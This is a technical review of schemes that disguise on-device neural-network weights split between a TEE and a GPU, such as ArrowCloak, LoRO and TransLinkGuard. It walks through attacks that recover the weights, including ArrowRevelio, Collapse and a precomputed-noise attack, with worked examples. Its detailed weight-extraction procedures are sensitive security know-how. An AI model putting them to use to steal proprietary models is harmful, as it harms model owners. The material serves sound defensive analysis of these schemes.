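Shuffling and scaling don't change the direction of any weight vector, so an attacker can match each one with a public vector. Adding a mask does change the direction, and two schemes from 2025 that use masks, ArrowCloak and LoRO, withstood the attacks their designers tried. But a TEE can remove a mask with little computation only if the mask has a simple structure, and two attacks from August and September 2026 use that structure to remove the mask without the key.

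### ArrowCloak's shared vector

Wang and colleagues published ArrowCloak together with ArrowMatch, as a defence against it. For each layer, the owner or the TEE combines the weight vectors in secret proportions to make one mask vector, v. It then multiplies each weight vector wᵢ by a secret number pᵢ, adds a secret multiple qᵢ of v, and shuffles the results:

wᵢ → pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

For the whole layer, this gives W* = (WD + vqᵀ)Π, where D holds the scaling factors pᵢ and q lists the multiples qᵢ. The mask vqᵀ has rank one because all its columns are multiples of v.

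Suppose a layer has three inputs and three neurons, and v is the sum of their weight vectors, (0, 0, 5):

| Private vector | p | q | Obfuscated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 1) | 2 | 8 | (6, 8, 42) |
| (−3, 0, 2) | 3 | 4 | (−9, 0, 26) |
| (0, −4, 2) | 1 | 10 | (0, −4, 52) |

The GPU receives the third vector, then the first, then the second. For the input (1, 1, 1), it returns 48, 56 and 17. The TEE recovers the correct results in three steps:

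1. It restores the order, which gives 56, 17 and 48.
2. It multiplies the input by v, which gives 5, and subtracts 8 × 5, 4 × 5 and 10 × 5. This leaves 16, −3 and −2.
3. It divides by 2, 3 and 1 to get 8, −1 and −2.

The TEE multiplies the input by v only once, however many neurons the layer has. Recovery therefore takes close to n·l operations, as the efficiency limit requires.

Suppose the public vectors are (3.1, 4, 0.9), (−3, 0.2, 2) and (0.1, −4, 2). All three obfuscated vectors are now closest to the second public vector, so ArrowMatch gets two of the three positions wrong.

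In Wang and colleagues' experiments with ArrowCloak, the average cosine distance between a private vector and its obfuscated version was about 0.90, compared with 1.00 for random pairs. ArrowMatch's surrogates scored an average of only 1.10 times the black-box baseline against ArrowCloak, compared with 1.65 times against the best earlier scheme in each test. ArrowCloak still leaked some information in a few cases, such as when BERT-Base classified text as positive or negative and the surrogate scored 73.51%, 18 points above the baseline.

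ArrowCloak took 42% to 50% longer than Slalom, the split without obfuscation, and was slightly slower than ShadowNet. Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights is as hard as a well-known problem in cryptography, but their argument has serious gaps.

### LoRO's low-rank masks

Before designing LoRO, Xiong and colleagues attacked the earlier schemes. They undid shuffling and scaling with a method that resembles ArrowMatch, and they also found a way to undo sparse masks, such as NNSplitter's. The attacker runs a few labelled examples through the obfuscated model and computes the gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the error. The altered weights have unusual gradients, so the attacker can find them and retrain only those.

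*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) describes another way to find altered weights, from the GroupCover paper. If the attacker sorts a layer's weights by size, ordinary trained weights form a smooth curve, while altered ones can form visible clusters.

A dense mask avoids both problems because it changes every weight. However, Xiong and colleagues estimate that removing an unstructured dense mask can make inference a hundred times slower. The masks for a model with seven billion parameters could also take up several gigabytes, while the secure memory of a TEE on a user's device is typically limited to 128 megabytes.

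LoRO builds dense masks from low-rank factors. For a 768 by 768 matrix, a mask of rank 2 changes all 589,824 weights, but its two factors contain only 3,072 numbers. LoRO also reuses a few factors to generate the masks for all layers, which reduces the secure memory it needs from gigabytes to tens of megabytes.

Xiong and colleagues report that LoRO reduced the accuracy of stolen models to 0.94 times the black-box level, compared with at least 3.37 times for earlier schemes. The user lost no accuracy. Inference took 1.49 times as long, apparently relative to an unprotected model, while running the entire model inside the TEE took 112 times as long.

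### Removing the mask with ArrowRevelio

ArrowCloak gives each weight vector a different multiple of the mask, but all the masks in a layer point along the same line. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* introduces ArrowRevelio, an attack that finds this line. It needs only the public checkpoint and one copy of the obfuscated weights. It works as follows:

1. **Find the mask's direction.** The attacker subtracts the average vector from all the obfuscated vectors and applies singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which they vary most. The strongest is the direction of the mask.
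2. **Project it out.** The attacker removes the part of every obfuscated and public vector that lies along this direction.
3. **Match.** The attacker pairs up what remains by cosine similarity, using the Hungarian algorithm.
4. **Fit.** For each pair, the attacker finds the scaling factor and the amount of mask that best turn the public vector into the obfuscated one.
5. **Reconstruct.** The attacker subtracts the fitted mask from the obfuscated vector and divides by the scaling factor.

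In the three-neuron example, the mask lies along the third axis, so projecting it out means ignoring the third number of every vector. The cosine similarities before and after are:

| Public vector | (0, −4, 52) | (6, 8, 42) | (−9, 0, 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.1, 4, 0.9) | 0.11 → −0.79 | 0.40 → 1.00 | −0.03 → −0.61 |
| (−3, 0.2, 2) | 0.55 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.55 | 0.80 → 1.00 |
| (0.1, −4, 2) | 0.51 → 1.00 | 0.27 → −0.78 | 0.42 → −0.02 |

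Every obfuscated vector now has one clear match. For (6, 8, 42) and its match (3.1, 4, 0.9), the best fit has a scaling factor of 1.98 and a mask of 40.2 along the third axis. Subtracting the mask and dividing by the scaling factor gives (3.04, 4.05, 0.90), which is close to the private vector (3, 4, 1).

The first two numbers have exactly the private ratio of 3 to 4, so the attacker has recovered what fine-tuning changed there. The third number is the public value. Along the mask's direction, the attacker can't tell how much of the obfuscated number is mask and how much is private weight.

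### Why the mask is so easy to find

Three vectors are too few to estimate the mask's direction well, but real layers have hundreds. ArrowCloak makes v by adding up many weight vectors, so v is usually much longer than any of them, and the masks dominate the obfuscated matrix. In the layers of three classification models, the estimated direction was never more than 0.032° from the true one. The ArrowRevelio paper also shows that, under reasonable conditions, the error bound shrinks as layers get wider.

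A smaller mask would be harder to detect but would also hide less. If the mask is perpendicular to the scaled weight vector and has the same length, the obfuscated vector still has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the private one. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, the next closest public vector had a similarity of only about 0.20, so ordinary matching would probably still work.

LoRO's mask may be even easier to remove. Zhou and colleagues describe LoRO as adding a mask to W without shuffling or scaling the weights. An attacker could therefore subtract the public weights from the obfuscated ones, leaving only the mask and the small changes from fine-tuning. If the mask is large enough to hide the weights, the few directions it spans should stand out from those changes.

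### How much ArrowRevelio recovers

The ArrowRevelio team tested six combinations of model and task, using ArrowCloak's published code to choose the secret numbers. The attack put between 99.92% and 100% of the vectors in the right position. The results for the three classification models, in per cent, were:

| Model and task | Protected model's accuracy | Recovered model's accuracy | Same answer from both |
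|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, recognising 100 kinds of image | 92.37 | 90.78 | 94.39 |
| BERT-Base, judging whether a text is positive | 91.63 | 91.86 | 99.54 |
| GPT-2, the same task | 90.83 | 91.06 | 97.94 |

These accuracies are more impressive than they would be for ArrowMatch, because ArrowRevelio uses no labelled examples and never queries the protected model. The attack also worked on a model that outlines polyps in medical images, where the recovered model's output agreed with the original's 98.35% of the time.

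The evidence is weaker for models that generate content. The team attacked two fine-tuned versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion and recovered essentially every position. Given the same prompts as the original, the recovered emoji generator kept the main subject but changed details such as accessories and backgrounds. The average pixel-level similarity was about 14 decibels for this generator and 19 for the other, while close copies of an image usually score above 30. Small errors in the weights probably build up over the many steps the model takes to produce an image.

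The attack also fails without the right public checkpoint. With a GPT-2 model that someone else had trained independently, it recovered 0.09% of the positions, about what guessing would achieve. But an attacker can identify the right checkpoint by measuring how much better each vector's best match is than its second best. The average gap was 0.805 for the right checkpoint and 0.009 for the wrong one.

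### Does a higher rank help?

A natural repair is to use several mask vectors instead of one. At rank r, each weight vector gets its own combination of r shared vectors, so the attacker has to project out r directions. The team tried this on BERT-Base, whose hidden state is 768 numbers wide:

| Mask rank | Positions recovered | Same answer as protected model | TEE's correction, relative to full multiplication |
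|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The attacker doesn't need to know the mask's rank in advance. Singular value decomposition lists the directions by strength, and the strength drops sharply after the last mask direction. This drop revealed the correct rank in all 72 layers at every setting tested.

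The matching works even at rank 512 because the mask leaves 256 directions unchanged, and these are enough to tell the vectors apart. The reconstruction gets worse because the attacker recovers only public values along the masked directions, like the third number in the example. At rank 512, two thirds of the directions are masked.

The last column of the table follows from the sizes of BERT-Base's matrices. Each block has four matrices of 768 by 768 and two of 768 by 3,072. For each token, one mask vector costs the TEE about as many multiplications as the matrix's two dimensions added together:

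4 × (768 + 768) + 2 × (768 + 3,072) = 13,824

Multiplying by the matrices themselves takes the product of the dimensions:

4 × (768 × 768) + 2 × (768 × 3,072) = 7,077,888

The second number is exactly 512 times the first. At rank 512, the TEE therefore does as much arithmetic to remove the masks as it would to run all these multiplications itself, and using the GPU no longer has any benefit.

An agreement of 48.05% is no better than chance on a task with two possible answers, but this figure probably overstates the protection because ArrowRevelio does not train the recovered model. A thief with a few hundred labelled examples could fine-tune it, starting from a mix of private and public weights.

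### How refreshed keys help the attacker

Copies of the weights made under different keys reveal the part that ArrowRevelio misses. In the three-neuron example, a mask along the third axis hides the third number of each private vector. A new copy with its mask along the first axis reveals that number.

Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, has three stages. It assumes that the TEE refreshes L, D and Π in the common form (W + S + L)DΠ but keeps the sparse mask S the same.

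Each copy has its own secret order, so the attacker must first match the vectors in one copy to those in another. Collapse does this by measuring rank, the number of independent directions in a set of vectors. Suppose the attacker takes k vectors from each of two copies, and each copy has a mask of rank r. If both sets come from the same k private vectors, the 2k vectors are built from k private directions and 2r mask directions, so their rank is k + 2r. Each vector in the second set that has no partner in the first adds one to the rank.

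For example, with 32 vectors from each copy and masks of rank 2, the rank is 36 if the sets match completely and 38 if only 30 vectors have partners. Scaling does not affect the rank. The attacker uses the test in this way:

1. Draw a random set from each copy, then swap vectors in and out of one set until the rank shows a complete match.
2. Remove one vector from each set. If the remaining vectors still match completely, the two removed vectors are partners.
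3. Once every vector in the sets has a partner, add one new vector to each set at a time to pair up the rest of the layer.

The random sets need only a few partners at the start. In a layer of 768 vectors with masks of rank 2, two random sets of 80 vectors contain enough partners about 94% of the time. The number of tests grows with the square of the layer's width.

To remove masks of rank 2, the attacker takes four aligned vectors from each of two copies. These eight vectors span an eight-dimensional space, with four dimensions from the private vectors and four from the two masks. Another four private vectors from the same copies give a second eight-dimensional space that includes the same four mask dimensions. The two spaces therefore intersect only in the mask directions.

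The attacker repeats this with a second pair of copies. Each pair reveals the part of each private vector that lies outside that pair's mask directions, and together the two pairs cover every direction. Solving a small system of equations for each vector then gives the part that the mask had hidden. Up to this point, Collapse has not used the public checkpoint.

The last stage, matching and fine-tuning, works like ArrowMatch, except that before fine-tuning the attacker replaces entries that differ unusually from their public counterparts with the public values. Those entries probably belong to the sparse mask.

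### Collapse against the published schemes

Zhou and colleagues first checked each stage on BERT-Base, with all four kinds of disguise applied together. Collapse aligned every vector across the copies and recovered the low-rank mask with 99.97% similarity. It then found every vector's original position and about 99% of the sparse mask's entries.

They then attacked five published schemes and the full common form on ten combinations of model and task. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

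| Weights available to the attacker | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (black-box baseline) | 62.51 |
| Disguised by LoRO | 90.63 |
| Disguised by ArrowCloak | 90.33 |
| Disguised by the full common form | 89.97 |
| Fully exposed | 91.11 |

Across the published schemes, Collapse averaged 1.45 times the black-box baseline, compared with 1.46 times for exposed weights. In all 60 tests, the surrogate's accuracy was within three percentage points of the accuracy achieved with exposed weights. The earlier figures of 0.94 for LoRO and 1.10 for ArrowCloak were therefore low because their designers tested them against weak attacks.

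Combining all four kinds of disguise in the full common form hardly helped either, lowering the surrogates' accuracy by less than half a point compared with ArrowCloak.

An owner can block the mask-removal stage by never changing the key, because that stage needs four different copies. But ArrowRevelio needs only one. Higher ranks could also stop Collapse. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, the second stage needs 6r independent directions, where r is the rank, so in a layer 768 numbers wide it would fail above rank 128. At that rank, the TEE would be doing about a quarter of the arithmetic that the owner wanted to move to the GPU.

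Refreshing the sparse mask as well may not stop the matching. Zhou and colleagues outline a version of Collapse for this case that repeats the rank tests on small random selections of rows, because some selections will contain no altered entries and give the normal rank. Altered entries raise the rank of the other selections, which also reveals where those entries are.

### Mixing columns and rows

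Both attacks depend on each obfuscated vector containing only one private vector. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose a repair that mixes both the private vectors and the rows of the weight matrix in secret pairs.

The two-neuron network from the earlier examples has a hidden weight matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 2), and the input (1, 1) should give (7, 2). Let M be the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (1, 1). For simplicity, the example uses M for both kinds of mixing and leaves out the masks:

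1. The TEE mixes the input and sends the GPU (1, 1)·M = (2, 3).
2. The GPU holds M⁻¹WM, which has rows (9, 14) and (−3, −4). It returns (9, 16).
3. The TEE subtracts to find the first result, 16 − 9 = 7, and then the second, 9 − 7 = 2.

The original weight vectors were (3, 4) and (0, 2). The GPU receives (9, −3) and (14, −4), neither of which points in the same direction as an original vector.

When Zhou and colleagues ran Collapse against this scheme, the surrogates averaged 1.00 times the black-box baseline. One BERT-Base block took 903 milliseconds, about the same as with ArrowCloak. Preparing the inputs took longer because the TEE has to mix them too.

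The individual values vary widely around the average, from 0.78 to 1.31. An attacker whose surrogate is worse than the baseline can use the baseline model instead. Choosing the better of the two in each of the nine tests gives an average accuracy of 65.6%, compared with 62.4% for the baseline alone. The clearest leak was with Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose surrogate classified texts as positive or not with 66.94% accuracy, compared with 51.17% for the baseline.

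A more serious limitation is that Collapse was not designed for this scheme. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence, and they do not claim that the scheme is secure in general.

Such an attack seems plausible. If the scheme mixed only columns, each obfuscated vector would lie close to a combination of two public vectors. A layer of 768 vectors has only 294,528 possible pairs, so an attacker could try them all. Mixing the rows as well prevents this search. But the two mixing matrices together have only about 3,072 non-zero entries, while the attacker sees 589,824 obfuscated weights. The public checkpoint may therefore contain enough information to determine the mixing, although finding the right pairs of rows and columns together could be difficult.

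### Mixing larger groups

Larger groups, like GroupCover's, are harder to guess. But according to Zhou and colleagues, GroupCover groups weight vectors by the distance between them rather than at random. Fine-tuning changes these distances very little, so an attacker may be able to work out the groups from the public checkpoint.

In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues mix weight vectors in small blocks over several rounds, shuffling them between rounds so that each vector influences many others. The transformed results can pass through several layers before the TEE is needed. They report that SLIM runs up to 13.8 times as fast as earlier schemes and provides robust security.

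SLIM does its mixing with Householder matrices, which are reflections. Combining reflections and permutations always gives an orthogonal matrix, however many rounds the scheme uses. MDIR, the method for detecting stolen models, estimates an unknown orthogonal matrix by comparing a disguised table of weights with a public one. If nothing else hides SLIM's weights, the same calculation might give an attacker a good first estimate of the secret mixing.

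### ConvShatter's shared kernels

Zheng and colleagues designed ConvShatter for convolutional networks. For each layer, the owner draws some random kernels and combines a few of them in secret proportions, leaving the rest as decoys. The owner then subtracts this combination from every real kernel, adds all the random kernels to the layer, and shuffles both the kernels and the channels within each one.

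Suppose two real kernels have the weights (3, 4, 1) and (−3, 0, 2), and the owner subtracts half of the random kernel (4, −2, 6) from each. The GPU receives (1, 5, −2), (−5, 1, −1) and (4, −2, 6). For the input (1, 1, 1), the GPU returns 4, −5 and 8. The TEE adds half of 8 to each of the first two results and gets 8 and −1, the same outputs the real kernels would give.

This takes little compute because the same correction works for every kernel in the layer, but the shared mask also cancels when an attacker subtracts one obfuscated kernel from another. In the example, (1, 5, −2) − (−5, 1, −1) = (6, 4, −1), which is the difference between the two real kernels. ArrowRevelio's first step, subtracting the average vector, would remove most of the mask. The attacker would still have to pick out the random kernels and restore the order of the channels.

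Zheng and colleagues also describe a version that uses different proportions for each kernel. The masks then no longer cancel, but they still lie in the few directions that the random kernels span. The GPU has all of the random kernels, so an attacker who can identify them could project the masks out.

The reported results are hard to interpret. Zheng and colleagues say that ConvShatter reduces the accuracy of stolen models to random guessing, even when the attacker has up to 10% of the training data. An attacker with that much data could ignore the disguised weights and fine-tune a public model, which should do much better than guessing. The abstract also reports 16% less overhead than comparable schemes, but the number appears beside a drafting note to replace it with the actual value.

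ConvShatter hides the network's inputs with noise and calculates the noise's effect in advance. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* describes how such noise can expose the key in other schemes.

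## Can the key be recovered without a public pretrained model?

An attacker may be able to recover the key even if the owner trained the model from scratch. ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio both compare the disguised weights with a public checkpoint, but the data that passes between the TEE and the GPU may also reveal the key. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu use this data to recover the secret permutations and the exact weights without any public model. Their attack works if the TEE takes a shortcut when it produces its random noise.

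### Why fresh noise is expensive

The attack targets systems like TransLinkGuard, in which the TEE adds a noise vector m (the one-time pad) to an input, then shuffles the sum to match the shuffled rows of a weight matrix W. The attacker already knows the input because the GPU computed it in the previous step, so only the noise hides the secret order. The TEE later has to subtract the noise's effect, mW, from the GPU's result.

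Computing the noise effect mW for fresh noise takes as much work as the multiplication the TEE offloads. In Llama 3-8B, the "down" matrix of each feed-forward layer is 14,336 by 4,096 and takes up 224 MB in the integer format the scheme needs. Saini and colleagues found that computing one noise effect took more than 70 milliseconds, or over two seconds per token for the model's 32 layers.

The shortcut is to prepare a small table of K noise vectors, n₁ to n_K, together with their effects. For each token, the TEE draws new random coefficients and mixes the table's entries:

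m = α₁n₁ + … + α_K·n_K and mW = α₁(n₁W) + … + α_K(n_K·W)

With ten noise vectors, the table needs only 0.7 MB per layer, and each noise effect takes 0.23 milliseconds. On a 128-token prompt, the model began to answer after 3.61 seconds, compared with 187 seconds when the TEE computed fresh noise. The TEE code was single-threaded, so a better implementation would probably narrow this gap.

### Two noise vectors in three dimensions

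The mixed noise is different every time, but it always lies in the space that the K noise vectors span. Suppose the TEE has the noise vectors n₁ = (3, 1, 1) and n₂ = (2, 0, 1), and its secret shuffle moves the first number to the end. The attacker doesn't know the noise vectors or the shuffle.

The attacker first gives the TEE the input (0, 0, 0) twice, so that the output is pure noise. If the TEE uses 2n₁ + n₂ = (8, 2, 3) and then n₁ + 3n₂ = (9, 1, 4), the attacker sees (2, 3, 8) and (1, 4, 9). These vectors span a plane, and every point on it satisfies

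first number + 2 × second number − third number = 0

All later noise satisfies this equation too, so it adds nothing to the sum on the left. The attacker now sends inputs that contain a single 1:

| Input | Noise added | Output after shuffling | Sum | New position of the 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (5, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 6) | −1 | Third |
| (0, 1, 0) | (11, 3, 4) | (4, 4, 11) | 1 | First |
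| (0, 0, 1) | (12, 2, 5) | (2, 6, 12) | 2 | Second |

A 1 in the first position adds 1 to the sum, a 1 in the second adds 2, and a 1 in the third adds −1. The three sums therefore determine the whole permutation.

With three independent noise vectors, the noise would fill the space and no such equation would exist. In a real layer, with 14,336 numbers and ten noise vectors, the attacker has 14,326 independent equations. To write them in matrix form, the attacker finds perpendicular unit vectors that span the observed noise, makes them the columns of a matrix Q and computes C = I − QQᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by C removes the noise and turns each single 1 into the column of C for its new position.

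### From one permutation to the whole model

Knowing the permutation, the attacker can put the rows of the down matrix back in order. The attacker then applies the same procedure to the TEE's output to find the permutation of the next layer and recover its attention matrices and its other feed-forward matrices. The attacker continues this way through the model.

Saini and colleagues measured how long it takes to recover one layer's secret permutation when the table has ten noise vectors:

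| Model | Numbers in the shuffled input | Queries | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 21,504 | 21,514 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3-70B | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 53,248 | 53,258 | 100.7 |

The attacker needs ten queries to learn the noise and one for each position. At this rate, recovering these permutations for all 32 layers of the smallest model would take about 3.3 hours. The attack code was single-threaded, so an attacker could make it faster.

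The attack failed with fewer than K noise samples and succeeded every time with K. The attacker doesn't need to know K beforehand, because the number of independent directions in the samples stops growing once it reaches K. Mixing a random subset of the noise vectors for each token only increased the number of samples the attacker needed.

Enlarging the table made the attack slower but no less successful. Memory also limits the size of the table. A TEE with 128 MB has room for at most about 56 noise vectors per layer of Llama 3-8B. Spanning the whole vector space would take 14,336 vectors and about 1 GB per layer, four and a half times the size of the weight matrix.

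The reconstructed Llama 3-8B scored 82.34% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the same as the original. It generated 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version. Unlike ArrowMatch, the attack needs no labelled examples. However, it targeted a simulation of the protocol, not a finished product.

### Can an attacker do it by watching?

The attack as described requires control over what the TEE processes, which the "honest-but-curious" attacker of Zhou and colleagues does not have. Saini and colleagues acknowledge that a TEE could look for suspicious queries, such as repeated zeros, and end the session.

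Ordinary traffic may be enough to recover the key, because shuffling and adding noise are both linear. Suppose the TEE processes the inputs (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Subtracting the last two from the first gives zero, so the same subtraction on the outputs leaves only noise. An observer could construct all the necessary queries this way from recorded data. For Llama 3-8B, about 14,346 tokens would be enough if their inputs were varied enough and the TEE drew new coefficients for each token. The observer would have to solve a large system of equations, but would not need to send any unusual inputs.

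### Does TransLinkGuard reuse its noise?

The TransLinkGuard paper does not mention the shortcut of mixing a few stored vectors. Li and colleagues call the noise a one-time pad, which implies that the TEE never reuses it, and write that the owner or the TEE can compute its effect "in an offline phase". Saini and colleagues infer the shortcut from the limits on memory and speed, and call the system they attacked "TLG-like". Their attack therefore breaks an efficient way of building TransLinkGuard, but a version with truly fresh noise would withstand it.

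*Pencil* (2024), a system for private collaborative learning, uses the same shortcut of mixing a fixed set of masks. *Pencil* acknowledges that this makes the masked data distinguishable from random data, but argues that extracting private information remains computationally hard if there are enough masks. This argument would not help TransLinkGuard, because its attacker already knows the values under the mask.

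### What the repairs cost

The most direct fix is to prepare a separate noise vector for every token in advance. In *Slalom* (2018), the TEE regenerates each noise vector from a short secret seed, so only the noise effects need to be stored, and these can stay encrypted outside the TEE. Loading them quickly requires a lot of ordinary memory or a fast disk.

For Llama 3-8B, the effects for one token would take up about 0.5 MB across the 32 layers. At the speed Saini and colleagues measured, the TEE would compute them for about 13,000 tokens in eight idle hours, filling nearly 7 GB.

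Saini and colleagues suggest that a trusted server could instead compute the noise effects and send them to the device. A 500-token answer would then use up about 260 MB of data, and the model would stop working once the downloaded data ran out. This removes much of the benefit of having the model on the device.

*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) uses a new secret matrix A for each batch instead of stored noise. The TEE multiplies the batch's hidden states H by A, which mixes the tokens' states together, and sends AH to the GPU. The GPU multiplies this by the weights W and returns AHW, and the TEE multiplies by A⁻¹ to get HW. In a test on random data, this added 20% to 33% to the running time for batches of 64 to 4,096 tokens.

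GELO protects users' inputs on servers where the attacker may know the weights, and it would be a poor substitute for TransLinkGuard's noise. If one number in the hidden state is twice another for every token, it is still twice the other after mixing, so an attacker who knows the original inputs could use such relationships to match positions. A phone that generates text for one user also processes one token at a time, so GELO would have no other tokens to mix it with.

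### An opening that fresh noise does not close

Li and colleagues' equations suggest that an attacker could find TransLinkGuard's permutations even if the noise were perfect. When the TEE adds a feed-forward layer's result to the hidden state, it also rearranges the hidden state from the current block's order to the next block's.

An attacker who controls the GPU could give the TEE a feed-forward input of all zeros and a hidden state with a single 1. The noise cancels, the feed-forward result is zero, and the 1 comes out in its new position. Normalisation changes the values, but the attacker can compare several queries to find where the 1 went. TransLinkGuard leaves the first block in its original order, so the attacker can work out every later permutation from there. It also uses the same permutation for the next block's attention matrices and for the rows of the current block's second feed-forward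 matrix, so an attacker who finds it can undo the permutation on all of them.

The TEE could check that its inputs come from a genuine computation, but this would add work. Even genuine data might leak the order, because the addition carries the old hidden state into the new one. Numbers at matching positions should therefore tend to rise and fall together.

Li and colleagues tested a different attack on this step, in which the attacker retrained the second feed-forward matrix and the normalisation layer from scratch with a small labelled set. With RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the attack was 78.12% accurate at judging whether a text is positive, compared with 75.80% for the black-box baseline. This shows only that the step is hard to learn from a few labels.

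### Recovery from scaled or shuffled weights

Soter's secret scaling factor is easier to find. According to Saini and colleagues, Soter sends inputs to the GPU without adding noise to hide them. If two neighbouring layers run on the GPU with a ReLU between them, the attacker can find the factor by dividing the first layer's disguised result by the second layer's input. Frequently changing the factor does not help, because one positive number in that input is enough to find it each time. The attacker would still lack the layers that Soter keeps inside the TEE.

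Statistics of the weights alone have so far been less useful without the original weights to compare against. Sorting the numbers in each row cancels any shuffling of the columns, since (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1) both become (1, 2, 3). *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) describes an attack that uses this to recover the order of the rows, but it needs the original matrix so that it can compare the sorted rows. Collapse, the attack by Zhou and colleagues, also needs the public checkpoint for its last stage.

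An attacker who only wants a working model does not need the owner's original order, as long as neighbouring layers use the same order. TransLinkGuard shuffles the learned factors of its normalisation layers but does not disguise them in any other way. If the same positions had unusually large factors in neighbouring blocks before shuffling, the attacker might be able to match some positions across blocks without running the model. Neither Li and colleagues nor Saini and colleagues tested this.

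## Why do these schemes lack a security definition, and what would one require?

When researchers broke ArrowCloak, LoRO and TransLinkGuard, they rarely contradicted a precise security claim, because the designers had mostly reported only that certain attacks failed. Few schemes have a security definition, partly because a disguise that takes little compute leaves too much structure in the weights to meet a strict one, and partly because nobody can prove how well an attacker could do without the weights.

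### The parts of a definition

A security definition specifies what the attacker sees and already knows, how much computing the attacker can do, what counts as winning, and the highest acceptable chance of winning. For a cipher with a 128-bit key, it might require that an attacker who can try 2⁸⁰ keys have at most a 2⁸⁰/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁴⁸ chance of finding the right one. A single attack that beats those odds with the same amount of computing would show that the cipher doesn't meet the definition.

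The first part should follow the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An owner can easily replace a leaked key, but not a method built into millions of phones. ModelObfuscator violates this principle because its random names and false layers only hinder people who don't know how its library works.

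### Telling real weights from fake ones

The designers of TEE schemes want the exposed weights to help an attacker no more than queries to the protected model would. Cryptographers express this goal with a simulator, a program that uses only public information and query access to produce fake obfuscated weights and fake messages between the TEE and the GPU. If no efficient attacker can tell the fakes from the real data, the real data help with theft no more than queries do, because the attacker could have run the simulator instead.

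ArrowMatch shows how a scheme fails this test. Suppose the simulator shuffles and rescales the public checkpoint and presents the result as the private model. The fake vectors match the public ones, as the real ones do, but the attacker can build a surrogate from each set and measure its accuracy. The surrogate built from the real weights usually reaches nearly the victim's accuracy, while the other should reach only roughly the black-box baseline because the fake weights contain nothing private. To do better, the simulator would have to steal the model through queries.

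Self-contained disguises fail too, because a thief can use canonicalization to get a complete set of working weights. A security definition for these disguises would have to be weaker or cover only some networks, since Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can obfuscate every program this strongly.

### What designers measure instead

Some designers count the possible keys, such as the 768! orderings of a layer, but ArrowMatch never has to search through them.

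Other papers test their schemes against a list of attacks. ArrowCloak did well against ArrowMatch but not against ArrowRevelio, which its designers had not considered. The abstract of SLIM, from a separate team of Wang and colleagues, claims "robust security guarantees" and cites evaluations as evidence. An evaluation can show that particular attacks failed, but it can't guarantee that others will fail.

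A third measure is the distance between the original and disguised weights. Wang and colleagues report that ArrowCloak moves the directions of weight vectors 961.94 times as far as earlier schemes, mainly because the earlier distances were close to zero. Distance is also a poor measure of how hard a change is to undo. For example, rotating every two-dimensional vector by 90 degrees changes (3, 4) to (−4, 3), which has a cosine similarity of 0 with the original, but anyone who knows the rule can reverse it.

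In 1997, Christian Collberg, Clark Thomborson and Douglas Low proposed judging software obfuscation by its potency and resilience, among other qualities. Potency is the relative increase in a program's complexity score. If the score is the number of neurons, the padded network that grew from two neurons to six has a potency of 6/2 − 1 = 2, even though an attacker can merge the extra neurons in a few steps.

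Resilience is closer to security, because it combines the effort of writing a tool to undo the obfuscation with the time and memory the tool needs. But it depends on the best tool anyone has thought of, and once somebody publishes a tool such as CANON, later attackers don't have to write their own.

### ArrowCloak and Learning with Errors

ArrowCloak's designers tried to go beyond such measures by arguing that recovering the weights amounts to solving Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that underlies many modern encryption schemes.

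LWE uses modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Suppose that number is 17 and the secret is (3, 5). The attacker sees random rows of numbers, each with a slightly wrong result:

| Public row | Row × secret | Remainder | Error | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 7) | 47 | 13 | +1 | 14 |
| (9, 2) | 37 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

These two equations would reveal the secret if they had no errors, but the usual method of combining equations to eliminate unknowns also combines and magnifies the errors. Cryptographers believe that no efficient method can find the secret when it has hundreds of numbers and the modulus and errors have suitable sizes.

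The remainders are essential. Without them, ordinary least squares, a standard way of fitting a line to data, can solve the problem under mild conditions, according to a proof cited in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. A real ArrowCloak layer uses ordinary decimal numbers and takes no remainders.

In matrix form, LWE publishes A and B = AS + E, where S is the secret and E contains the errors. To write ArrowCloak this way, let W be the private weights, W₀ the public checkpoint and H the combined effect of the scaling, mask and shuffle. The obfuscated weights are W* = WH, so W = W*·H⁻¹. Adding W₀ − W to both sides gives

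W₀ = W*·H⁻¹ + (W₀ − W)

This looks like LWE, with the public checkpoint as B, the obfuscated weights as A, the inverse of the disguise as the secret S, and the changes from fine-tuning as the errors E. Wang and colleagues then multiply each matrix by a power of two and round the entries to whole numbers.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* identifies three gaps in this argument.

**The reduction runs the wrong way.** To show that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE, its designers would have to turn any LWE problem into an ArrowCloak problem, so that a method for breaking ArrowCloak would also solve LWE. They instead rewrote ArrowCloak in the form of LWE, which doesn't show that it is hard to break, because easy problems can also take the form of hard ones. For example, large systems of polynomial equations can be extremely hard to solve, but 2 + 3 = x is also a polynomial equation and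 is easy.

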